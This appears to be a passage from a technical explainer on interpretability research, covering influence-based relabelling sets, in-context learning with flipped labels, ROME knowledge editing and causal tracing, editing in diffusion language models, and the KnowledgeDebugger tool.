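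In one example from the removal paper, a training label is correct but arguably irrelevant. A model judged a positive movie review to be negative, and the review mentioned sex and drugs. Removing one negative training review that also mentioned them would have reversed the decision. The two reviews have little else in common, and Yang and colleagues argue that this superficial resemblance may be grounds for overturning the prediction.

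But the existence of a small set doesn't show that a prediction is wrong. Changing enough labels can reverse correct predictions too, and someone could use the method to do that. Several different sets may also flip the same prediction, so the one the algorithm finds isn't necessarily *the* cause. In another of the hate-speech examples, the prediction for a sentence about heroism depended on the label of a training text, "TRUTH NO LIE.", which shares no words with it. Perhaps the prediction was so close to the threshold that changing many other labels would have flipped it as well. Predictions closer to the threshold do tend to have smaller sets, although the researchers also found small sets for some confident predictions.

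The labels in a relabelling set are not necessarily mistakes either. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random and searched for relabelling sets behind the resulting errors. On the hate-speech data, 87% of the labels in these sets were among those they had flipped. On the loans and movie reviews, only 34% and 38% were, hardly better than picking labels at random. The removal sets did better there, at 63% and 46%. A possible explanation is that the removal formula gives most weight to examples whose labels the model assigns a low probability, as it often does with wrong labels, while the relabelling formula ignores how probable the label is. Yang and colleagues recommend relabelling because it leaves a person fewer examples to check. But for someone looking for mistakes, the share of those examples that are mistakes matters more, and that share was higher for removal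 on two of the three datasets.

The best evidence that relabelling sets can point to a real cause comes from a test in which Yang and colleagues deliberately biased the training data. They gave 40% of loan applicants an arbitrary "tag X" and the rest "tag Y", then changed the labels of 90% of the creditworthy tag X applicants to "default". When the trained model misjudged a tag X applicant, the tampered records made up 60% of the relabelling set on average, compared with 23% for tag Y applicants. A rejected applicant with tag X could have used such a set to show that the records behind the decision were skewed.

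### Why large neural networks are harder

The derivation assumes that training ends at the only minimum of a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, where the gradient is zero. Logistic regression with a penalty term meets these conditions, so retraining it on slightly different data leads to a nearby solution.

Large neural networks don't meet these conditions. Their loss has many low points, and training usually stops before it reaches the bottom of any of them. Retraining with one label changed can produce quite different weights, partly because the data is shuffled randomly. Even if the formula correctly described a small shift around the current weights, the retrained model might differ from that prediction for reasons unrelated to the label.

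The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights also has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it, which adds further error. The experiments with BERT avoided these problems because they trained only a logistic regression on top of its vectors. Yang and colleagues point to work by Grosse and colleagues (2023) that extends influence functions to large language models, but leave adapting their own search to such models for future work.

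An explanation system for a large model could still use influence estimates to suggest which labels to investigate. To show that a label mattered, it would have to retrain the model several times with the old label and several times with the new one, and compare the two groups.

### Flipping the labels in a prompt

Labels in a prompt are much easier to change than labels in the training data. Language models can learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, a prompt might contain some movie reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and end with an unlabelled review for the model to classify. A researcher can change the labels and see the model's new answer in seconds.

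A model could answer such a prompt correctly in two ways. It might work out from the examples which reviews go with which word, or it might recognise a familiar task and rely on what "positive" and "negative" already mean. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) calls these task learning and task retrieval. Both lead to the same answer when the labels are correct, but to opposite answers when the labels are swapped so that every good review is "negative".

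The first influential experiment used random labels instead of swapped ones. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights on up to 26 datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. They tested each model in two ways, choosing either the label that was most probable given the text or the label that made the text most probable. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by at most about five points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

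Models still usually performed better with randomly labelled examples than with none. Showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format mattered more than labelling the examples correctly. When Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random English words, models that predicted the label from the text lost 5 to 16 points.

Min and colleagues took this as strong evidence that models don't rely on the pairing of texts and labels. But random labels follow no rule, so even a model that can learn from the pairing would have nothing to learn from them. Swapped labels do follow a rule, and even in this study one model, GPT-J, scored nearly ten points lower in classification when the labels were consistently wrong.

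In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt, from none to all. They tested five model families on six two-label tasks, with 32 examples per prompt, and scored the answers against the unflipped labels. When all the labels are flipped, a model that follows the examples should therefore score well below 50%, while one that relies on the words' usual meaning should keep its original score.

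The small models' scores hardly changed. Among the large ones, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer more than three-quarters of the time. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, and the largest GPT-3 model only to about 50%.

A score near 50% is hard to interpret. The model might be guessing, or it might follow the examples for some texts and the usual meanings of the labels for others. Comparing its answers with those it gives for the same texts when the examples are correctly labelled, and checking the probability it gives each label, would help to tell these cases apart.

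Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". These words have no usual meaning for the examples to contradict, so this version tests only whether a model can learn which label goes with which kind of input. Large models did well and small ones much worse.

### Training that makes models harder to flip

Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM with instruction tuning, which is further training in following instructions. It learned "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM but followed swapped labels less well, and its accuracy never fell clearly below 50% at any model size. Instruction tuning doesn't always prevent flipping, since text-davinci-002 flipped labels despite having gone through it. Wei and colleagues concluded from the comparison with PaLM that instruction tuning strengthens both the ability to learn from examples and the reliance on labels' usual meanings, but strengthens the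 reliance more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found a way to reverse this by training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. The models then followed swapped labels much better, although their training had included none.

Later work supports the idea that this kind of training makes models less responsive to examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared original and instruction-tuned models across many tasks and found that current instruction tuning generally reduces what it calls in-context steerability. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that the loss grows with the intensity of training. Nearly all assistants go through such training, so the results for the original PaLM may not apply to them.

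### What newer tests show

The view that small models can't follow swapped labels has become less certain, but Krishna Kumar (2025) supports it in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight examples. On movie-review sentences, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with swapped ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples in a prompt cannot override what labels mean to models of this size.

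The fall of 45 points shows that the model did respond to the labels. Its accuracy was still dropping as the number of examples rose to eight, a quarter as many as Wei and colleagues used. The prompt also began by telling the model to classify reviews as "POS" or "NEG", so to follow the examples it had to go against the ordinary meaning of its instructions.

With other tasks or more examples, small models can do better. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) got a model to flip its labels for financial news, but this took far more examples than getting a model to adopt a persona. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*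 (2026) found something similar in models that also process images, using up to 32 examples with versions of Qwen3-VL that have 2 to 235 billion weights. Most of this evidence still fits what Kossen, Gal and Rainforth concluded in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt but models struggle to overcome their earlier preferences completely.

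In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested open models, including one with 70 billion weights, on political texts such as news reports of protests. They added the definitions that researchers had written for each category. When they attached each definition to a different label, Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the swapped definitions. On the protest reports, it gave the original label 56% of the time and the label whose new definition fit the text 11% of the time.

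Labelled examples had more effect than written definitions. Mishra and colleagues selected training texts similar to the one the model had to classify, then swapped two labels among them, for instance "protest" and "rally". Some of the model's earlier answers switched from one of these labels to the other. Adding the written definitions weakened this effect but did not remove it. In a further test, they relabelled the examples to match the reassigned definitions, and the models followed those definitions much more often.

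The leading closed models seem to be missing from this literature, but a related result shows that even examples with unchanged labels can affect them in unexpected ways. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. It was right 92.9% of the time without examples and 53.9% of the time with a standard set of them, because it then answered "yes" to nearly every clause. Experiments that flip labels should therefore use the same examples with their original labels as the baseline, not a prompt without examples.

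### Learning a rule or copying a label

A model can also respond to labels without learning any rule from them. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples that all had the same label, then asked about an item from the other category. In one task, which was to tell dogs from cats, the models correctly identified descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time after eight "cat" examples, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt contained both labels.

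The models still seem to have processed the descriptions. When Liu decoded the internal states of Llama-3.2-1B layer by layer, the correct answer was ahead almost every time in the middle layers, but later layers overrode it. Adding one correct "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came at the end of the prompt, but had no effect when it came at the beginning.

This makes the results of label editing harder to interpret in an explanation session. Suppose a prompt contains four offensive and four harmless messages, and a user changes the label of one message about throwing shade from "offensive" to "not offensive". If the model now lets the brunch message through, it may have learned something about the phrase. But it could also be responding to the prompt having five "not offensive" labels instead of four, or to the position of the edited label, which may be near the end.

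The user can separate these explanations by changing a second label in the opposite direction, which keeps the totals equal, and by repeating the test with the examples in different orders. As a control, the user can also edit the label of a message that has nothing to do with shade. If that changes the answer just as often, the phrase was not the reason for the change.

The same concern applies to the label swaps by Mishra and colleagues. They chose examples similar to the text to be labelled, so one label often dominates the prompt, and swapping two labels changes which label dominates. On the two datasets where the examples helped most, giving each text the most common label among its selected examples, without any language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples brought. A model could therefore switch its answer just by following the majority label.

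If a model labels good reviews "negative" after 32 swapped examples in a well-controlled test, it can follow examples against the usual meaning of the label words. With ordinary labels, the same model may still rely mostly on that meaning, since nothing in the prompt contradicts it. The test also doesn't show which training labels shaped the model.

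## ROME and the rewriting of a single fact in a model's weights

Label edits change the examples a model learns from, while knowledge editing changes its weights directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and much of the later work on knowledge editing builds on it or challenges it.

ROME treats a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and changes the object, for instance to Paris. For the brunch message, the subject would be "throwing shade", the relation "means", and the object would change from "abuse" to "banter".

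Meng and colleagues built ROME to test a theory about where language models store facts, not to keep large models up to date. They reasoned that if the theory was right, they should be able to replace a fact by editing the model at the predicted location.

### Causal tracing in three runs

The theory came from causal tracing, mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The model should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Tracing runs the prompt through the model three times.

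1. *Clean run.* The model processes the prompt normally, and the software records the vector at every word position in every layer.
2. *Corrupted run.* The software adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as they enter the model. The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. *Restored run.* The noise stays, but at one position in one layer the software puts back the vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

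The indirect effect of a vector is the probability that its restoration wins back:

$$\text{IE} = p_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt had large effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. A group of much earlier vectors, at the last piece of the subject's name ("Needle"), was unexpectedly influential too. Restoring a single vector there, in layer 15, raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points on average.

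Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of only the feed-forward blocks or only the attention parts, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last piece of the subject, restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. They also restored a vector while keeping the later feed-forward blocks at that position fixed at their corrupted outputs. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so those vectors must act through the feed-forward blocks above them.

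These results are averages, and some facts don't fit them. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive word was "Windows" rather than "Player". *KnowledgeDebugger* also found that rewording a prompt can move the traced location of the same fact by several layers.

Based on the averages, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward blocks retrieve a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle block could hold any fact, in which case rewriting one block should be enough to change a fact.

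### A store of keys and values

ROME changes only $W$, the second of the two matrices in a feed-forward block. It treats the input vector to $W$ as a key, $k$, and the output vector as a value, $v = Wk$. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) A single matrix can hold many such pairs, although keys that point in similar directions interfere with one another.

To edit a fact, ROME needs a key for the subject and a value for the new answer.

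- *The key, $k_*$.* The model generates 50 short random texts, and the software adds the subject to the end of each. It then averages the vectors that arrive at $W$ at the last piece of the subject's name.
- *The value, $v_*$.* The software searches by gradient descent for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that position. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a landmark. The search leaves the weights alone.

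The key depends on the subject but not on the relation, because GPT-2 reads from left to right and the vector at "Needle" cannot contain anything about the words that follow. A question about the Space Needle's height therefore retrieves the same altered value as a question about its city, so the edit may also change the model's answer about the height. *ALOE* (2026), a paper on a newer editing method, lists damage to other facts about the same subject as a known fault of current editors.

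The search can return any vector that leads the later layers to predict "Paris" without too large a penalty, so $v_*$ need not resemble a vector the model would produce for a fact it learned in training.

### Deriving the update

Suppose the columns of a matrix $K$ are the keys that the block already holds, and the columns of $V$ are their values. ROME assumes that training has made $WK$ as close to $V$ as possible, in the sense of least squares. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

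$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while satisfying $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly. The standard method for minimising under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, adds one term with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Write $C$ for $KK^\top$ and subtract the first equation from the second. The old values $V$ cancel, so the editor never needs to know them:

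$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Requiring $\hat W k_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the full update is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. Nobody can list the keys a model acquired in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the keys the model produces on a sample of Wikipedia text.

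The update affects other keys as well. For any key $k$, the output moves by

$$\hat W k - Wk = \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every key receives the same correction, scaled by a factor $\alpha$ that is 1 for the edited key and should be near 0 for unrelated keys. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) call $\alpha$ the trigger strength in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*.

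Two dimensions are enough to see what happens. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that each key initially returns itself, and let $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (0,1)$. The correction is $v_* - Wk_* = (-1,1)$, and the update gives

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ is at right angles to the edited key, so it still returns $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.6,0.8)$ overlaps with the edited key, so the edit unintentionally adds 0.6 of the correction to its output, which changes from $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(0,1.4)$.

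$C$ is meant to limit such leaks. The identity matrix corresponds to a sample in which $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each occur once and $(0.6,0.8)$ never occurs. If $(0.6,0.8)$ also occurs nine times, $C$ changes and the formula protects that key much better.

| Key | Value before | After the edit, $C$ the identity | After the edit, $(0.6,0.8)$ common |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
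| $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0.64,0.36)$ |
| $(0.6,0.8)$ | $(0.6,0.8)$ | $(0,1.4)$ | $(0.51,0.89)$ |

The damage has moved to $(0,1)$, which is now the rarer key. A real block has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to keep keys apart, but the formula still protects keys that are common in the sample text better than rare ones. The edit is most likely to leak to rare subjects whose keys resemble the edited one.

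Trigger strength also helps show whether a failed edit reached its target. The brunch message contains "threw so much shade", so its key at "shade" differs from $k_*$, the key for "throwing shade". If the label doesn't change and $\alpha$ is close to 0 at "shade", the edit never reached the message, so the unchanged label isn't evidence about whether the definition matters. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the new value entered the computation without changing the label, although other layers may have compensated for it.

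### Four measures of an edit

Researchers commonly judge an edit by four properties. The examples below use an edit by Meng and colleagues that made GPT-2 XL give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field.

| Measure | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the model give the new answer to the prompt used for the edit? | "Pierre Curie's area of work is" leads to "medicine" |
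| Generalisation | Does the new answer hold when the wording changes? | "Pierre Curie's expertise is in the field of" also leads to "medicine" |
| Locality | Do unrelated facts stay as they were? | The physicist Robert Millikan keeps his field |
| Portability | Do facts that follow from the new one change with it? | The model puts Curie in a medical faculty |

Terminology varies between papers. Meng and colleagues call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity", while *KnowledgeDebugger* uses "locality" to mean that an edit changes only a few weights.

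### Earlier editors and ROME's original results

Other editing methods came before ROME. *Editable Neural Networks* (2020) trained a model in advance so that its errors would be easy to patch later. KnowledgeEditor and MEND, both from 2021, instead trained a second network to predict the weight change that would produce a requested edit. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) found that these second networks fail as edits accumulate, because they learned from the model's original weights, and that retraining one after each edit would take hours.

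ROME needs no second network. It is also based on an explicit claim about how the model stores facts, so Meng and colleagues could treat its success as evidence about the model.

An existing benchmark of question-and-answer facts, zsRE, could barely tell whether editors damaged other knowledge. Accuracy on its unrelated facts stayed between 23% and 25% whichever editor they used. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and with questions about similar subjects. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately:

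| Editor | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The other editors either failed on many paraphrases or changed the answers for similar subjects. For instance, when Curie's field was edited to medicine, KnowledgeEditor and MEND also changed Millikan's field to medicine, but ROME did not.

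CounterFact's scores make ROME's edits look more thorough than they were, because an edit counts as successful if the new answer is even slightly more probable than the old one. After a ROME edit, the new answer led by 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt but by only 62.7 on paraphrases. The paraphrases also keep the subject's exact wording, so the paraphrase score of 96.4% doesn't show that an edit to "throwing shade" would also work on prompts that say "threw so much shade".

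Meng and colleagues reported other limits themselves. ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so a model that now places the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as the landmark of Seattle. Fifteen volunteers compared texts that models generated after edits to 50 facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but they rated ROME's text as somewhat less fluent. Later researchers found that some single ROME edits wreck the whole model. Successors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit handle many facts at once.

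### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

ROME worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and its edits generalised best around layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with editing success fact by fact in GPT-J and found the two almost unrelated. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT edit successfully. The tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others.

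ROME's near-perfect scores could be partly responsible, since a correlation can hardly appear when almost every edit succeeds. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and four tasks besides inserting a false answer:

- making the model give the answer it had produced when the subject was noisy;
- erasing the correct answer;
- making the correct answer more probable;
- forcing the correct answer out of the model despite a noisy subject.

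Over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, leaving 41.5% that tracing could have explained. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with forcing the answer from a noisy subject, the task designed to resemble tracing. It helped little even with erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location should matter most.

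Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where information about a fact appears as the model processes a prompt, which need not be the best place to intervene. They don't conclude that tracing is worthless. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a strong edit in one layer could override what several others contribute. They leave open how this works, given that a transformer's layers are not interchangeable.

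*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proposes a mechanism by which a rank-one edit can change a fact even in a block that normally plays no part in recalling it. The edit works by connecting a direction in the block's input that distinguishes the subject from others to a direction in its output that the later layers treat as the new answer. Any block between the layers that supply information about the subject and the layers that use it is likely to have both directions.

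In a small GPT-2 model, the matrix $W$ turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the directions in its input have no effect on its output, and the block does not use information that varies along them. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a change along a single direction of the block's internal activity closely reproduced the effect of a ROME edit. When the experimenters removed the part of that direction that the original $W$ ignores, the rewrite score fell from close to ROME's own to below 0.001. The change therefore depended on differences between subjects that the block had not been using. The match was close only in those layers, so it explains less about edits in the early layers.

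Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a false location can look convincing. They studied truthfulness rather than single facts, in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up its attention layers). An earlier method had used simple classifiers to find the 16 heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones, and then shifted the activity of those heads. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than shifting 16 random heads.

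They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The 16 selected heads now did about as well as changing attention weights throughout the model, but randomly chosen heads often did just as well. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five matched the full-model result, though none of these had stood out in the original search. The selected heads had seemed special because the method used the same measurements to choose the heads and to design the edit.

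For single facts, the comparable check is to repeat an edit in other layers, searching again for the best value in each. If the edit works equally well in most of them, its success is weak evidence of where the fact was stored. Even if the edit works in only one layer, that layer may just be a convenient place to intervene.

### How editors choose a layer now

Much recent work looks directly for the layer where editing works best. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) defines a fact's "decisive layer" as the one where an intervention steers the model most effectively towards the new answer, regardless of where the fact is stored. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the same layer is best for most facts, regardless of their content, and that existing selection methods fail to find it. This fits Hase and colleagues' result that the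 choice of layer mattered far more than where tracing located each fact.

Some methods still choose a layer for each fact. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) picks the layer that responds most strongly to the fact and edits it along with its two neighbours. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for tracing, in a version of Gemma 3 that handles images as well as text. Layers chosen by tracing beat a fixed choice of the last three layers on four of five measures. Three of those gains were under half a point, and the fourth, on a measure of generalisation, was from 70.9 to 75.0. The last three layers are also a weak comparison, since the same paper argues that edits there capture only superficial patterns. A fairer test would compare tracing with the best fixed layers.

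The original case for editing early and middle feed-forward blocks is also weaker now. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several 2025 studies in which edits to deeper feed-forward blocks and attention components worked better. It also warns that current methods often change a model's output without giving it knowledge it can reason with.

### Other left-to-right models

Meng and colleagues worked with the GPT family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern of strong effects in early feed-forward blocks. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the strongest effects came from attention in the earliest layers.

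The evidence for the finding about Qwen is mixed. When Choe and colleagues held the early attention modules to their corrupted outputs, the restored vectors lost little of their effect, which suggests that attention wasn't essential. They judged this test too weak and instead blocked the outputs of five layers at a time. In that test, attention mattered more than the feed-forward blocks. But the test scored how many of the model's 50 most likely next words were related to the subject, so it measured general associations with the subject more than recall of a particular fact.

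The Qwen and DeepSeek models in their main results also had only 1.5 billion weights. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and found that early attention had some effect, but the main site was again feed-forward. In the original study, early attention also had a more noticeable effect in GPT-J than in GPT-2, so model families may differ only in degree.

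Researchers have also used these methods on models other than ordinary text transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, which is not a transformer, and *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) traced facts in models that receive spoken prompts. Nearly all of this work concerns facts with a subject, a relation and an object. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that such facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to edit and score, and that it remains open whether other things a model learns have similar locations.

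### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models are a harder test because they start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in varying order, instead of writing from left to right. Each position can use the words on both sides of it.

Park and Jo compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of the same size. In all four models, tracing pointed to early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the last piece of the subject's name. The effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts on which both kinds of model were equally confident. Edits also worked best at the last piece of the subject's name. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying out edits.

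With MEMIT as the editor, one-token answers went in almost as well as in the left-to-right models. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Longer answers did not. Each figure below is the share of 200 edits that succeeded:

| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA-3 (left to right) | LLaDA (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 (left to right) | Dream (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
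| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

CounterFact would have hidden this, because about 98% of its new answers are a single token for LLaDA.

The failures came from how the editor computes the new value. It searches for a vector that works when the whole answer is blank, but a diffusion model also has to predict tokens when part of the answer is already filled in. Park and Jo took edits to LLaDA that worked with every position blank and filled in the first correct token. The model then got a later token wrong in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the answer's length. When they included partly filled answers in the search, success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. They edited the same layers as before, so the earlier failures were not evidence of where the models keep these facts.

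Guo and colleagues found that the key is different in LLaDA, a diffusion model. In GPT-2, the vector at "Needle" cannot reflect the words after it, whereas LLaDA's first attention layer adds information about the relation at the subject's position. The next eight feed-forward blocks use the combination to retrieve the fact. The first attention layer kept 84% of its effect when the subject's position could take information only from the relation words. Two wordings of the same question therefore produce different keys, and an edit made with one wording may not work for the other.

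Computing the key and value from many versions of the statement, with some of the relation words hidden, helped the edit cover more wordings. Success on paraphrases rose from 72% to 99% in Dream and from 54% to 68% in LLaDA, compared with an edit that always left the relation visible.

The same approach made edits work in reverse, so that a model edited to give a new object for a subject could also output the subject when prompted with the object. Editing only the forward direction left LLaDA's accuracy on reverse questions unchanged at 22%. Adding keys for the reverse direction, again with some words hidden, raised it to 63%, and raised Dream's from 20% to 84%. Published editing methods for left-to-right models improve accuracy on such questions by less than three percentage points.

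The trigger strengths explain much of this. After a forward edit to LLaDA, reworded questions triggered about 0.6 of the correction and reverse questions only 0.08. With a reverse key, reverse questions triggered 0.56. Prompts about other subjects stayed at 0.03, so the wider reach did not come from the correction being triggered by prompts in general.

Guo and colleagues edited two models, LLaDA and Dream, to add the answers to 2,272 questions that each model had originally got wrong. When they reworded the questions and let the models answer freely, LLaDA was fully correct on only 13% and Dream on only 20%.

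## KnowledgeDebugger, a tool for editing a fact and watching each layer

Most tests of knowledge editing check the model's final answer. An edited model might compute that answer differently from a model that learned the same fact in training. KnowledgeDebugger is a graphical tool for editing a fact and then looking for such differences layer by layer.

### LM-Debugger, the forerunner

KnowledgeDebugger extends LM-Debugger, a tool from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022). At each layer, LM-Debugger applies to the residual stream the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end to score possible next words. This shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. For the prompt "The book is for", GPT-2's leading words after layer 4 include "example" and "instance". By layer 20 they are "anyone", "beginners", "adults" and "readers", which all describe who the book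 is for.

LM-Debugger also splits up the work of each feed-forward block. The block's second matrix, $W$, turns a key $k$ into an output, which is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns:

$$Wk = \sum_i k_i\, w_i$$

Each column $w_i$ is a fixed vector that makes certain words more likely, and $k_i$ measures how strongly the current text activates it. The user can switch a column off, which sets $k_i$ to zero, or on, which raises $k_i$ to the highest value in that layer.

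GPT-2 continues "My wife is working as a" with "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". Geva and colleagues searched for columns that favour words like "software" and "engineer", and switched on the two they found. The top words became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". The weights stayed the same, so this shows that the two columns can push the prediction towards software jobs, but not that GPT-2 predicted "nurse" because they were inactive.

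### A session from prompt to comparison

Eric Benz and three colleagues at Heidelberg University released *KnowledgeDebugger* in July 2026. It keeps LM-Debugger's functions and adds seven ways of editing a model's knowledge, including ROME and MEMIT. These methods come from a software library that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented in *EasyEdit*. The library runs very different editing methods through one command, which takes a requested change and returns the edited weights. Speed matters in an interactive session. In the *EasyEdit* tests, ten ROME edits to a 7-billion-weight model took 188 seconds. MEND took six seconds, but it requires training a second network beforehand.

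A session might go like this:

1. The user types "Elon Musk was born in" and asks the model to continue. It answers "South Africa".
2. The user runs a trace, which lists the top ten words at each layer and the most active columns.
3. The user requests a ROME edit that changes the birthplace to Germany. The edit joins a queue, in which the user can reorder edits and turn each one on or off.
4. With the edit on, the user runs the trace again. The tool now also reports where "Germany" ranks at each layer, even if it is far below the top ten.
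5. The user compares the two traces, then saves the settings and results in a file that someone else can load.

The tool also reports the size of the weight change and the model's perplexity on a small set of texts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th of $N$ tokens. A perplexity of 70 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely options at each token. A sharp rise in perplexity after an edit suggests that the edit damaged the model generally.

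### An answer that arrives early

Benz and colleagues tried the Musk edit on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Before the edit, no word connected with South Africa reached the top ten until layer 39, where "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", ranked eighth. "South" ranked first at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24.

They count this as 15 layers earlier and conclude that the model doesn't treat the new birthplace like a fact it learned in training. The count compares the layer where "Germany" takes the lead with the layer where "Cape" first appears. If we compare the layers where each answer takes the lead, the gap is 18 layers.

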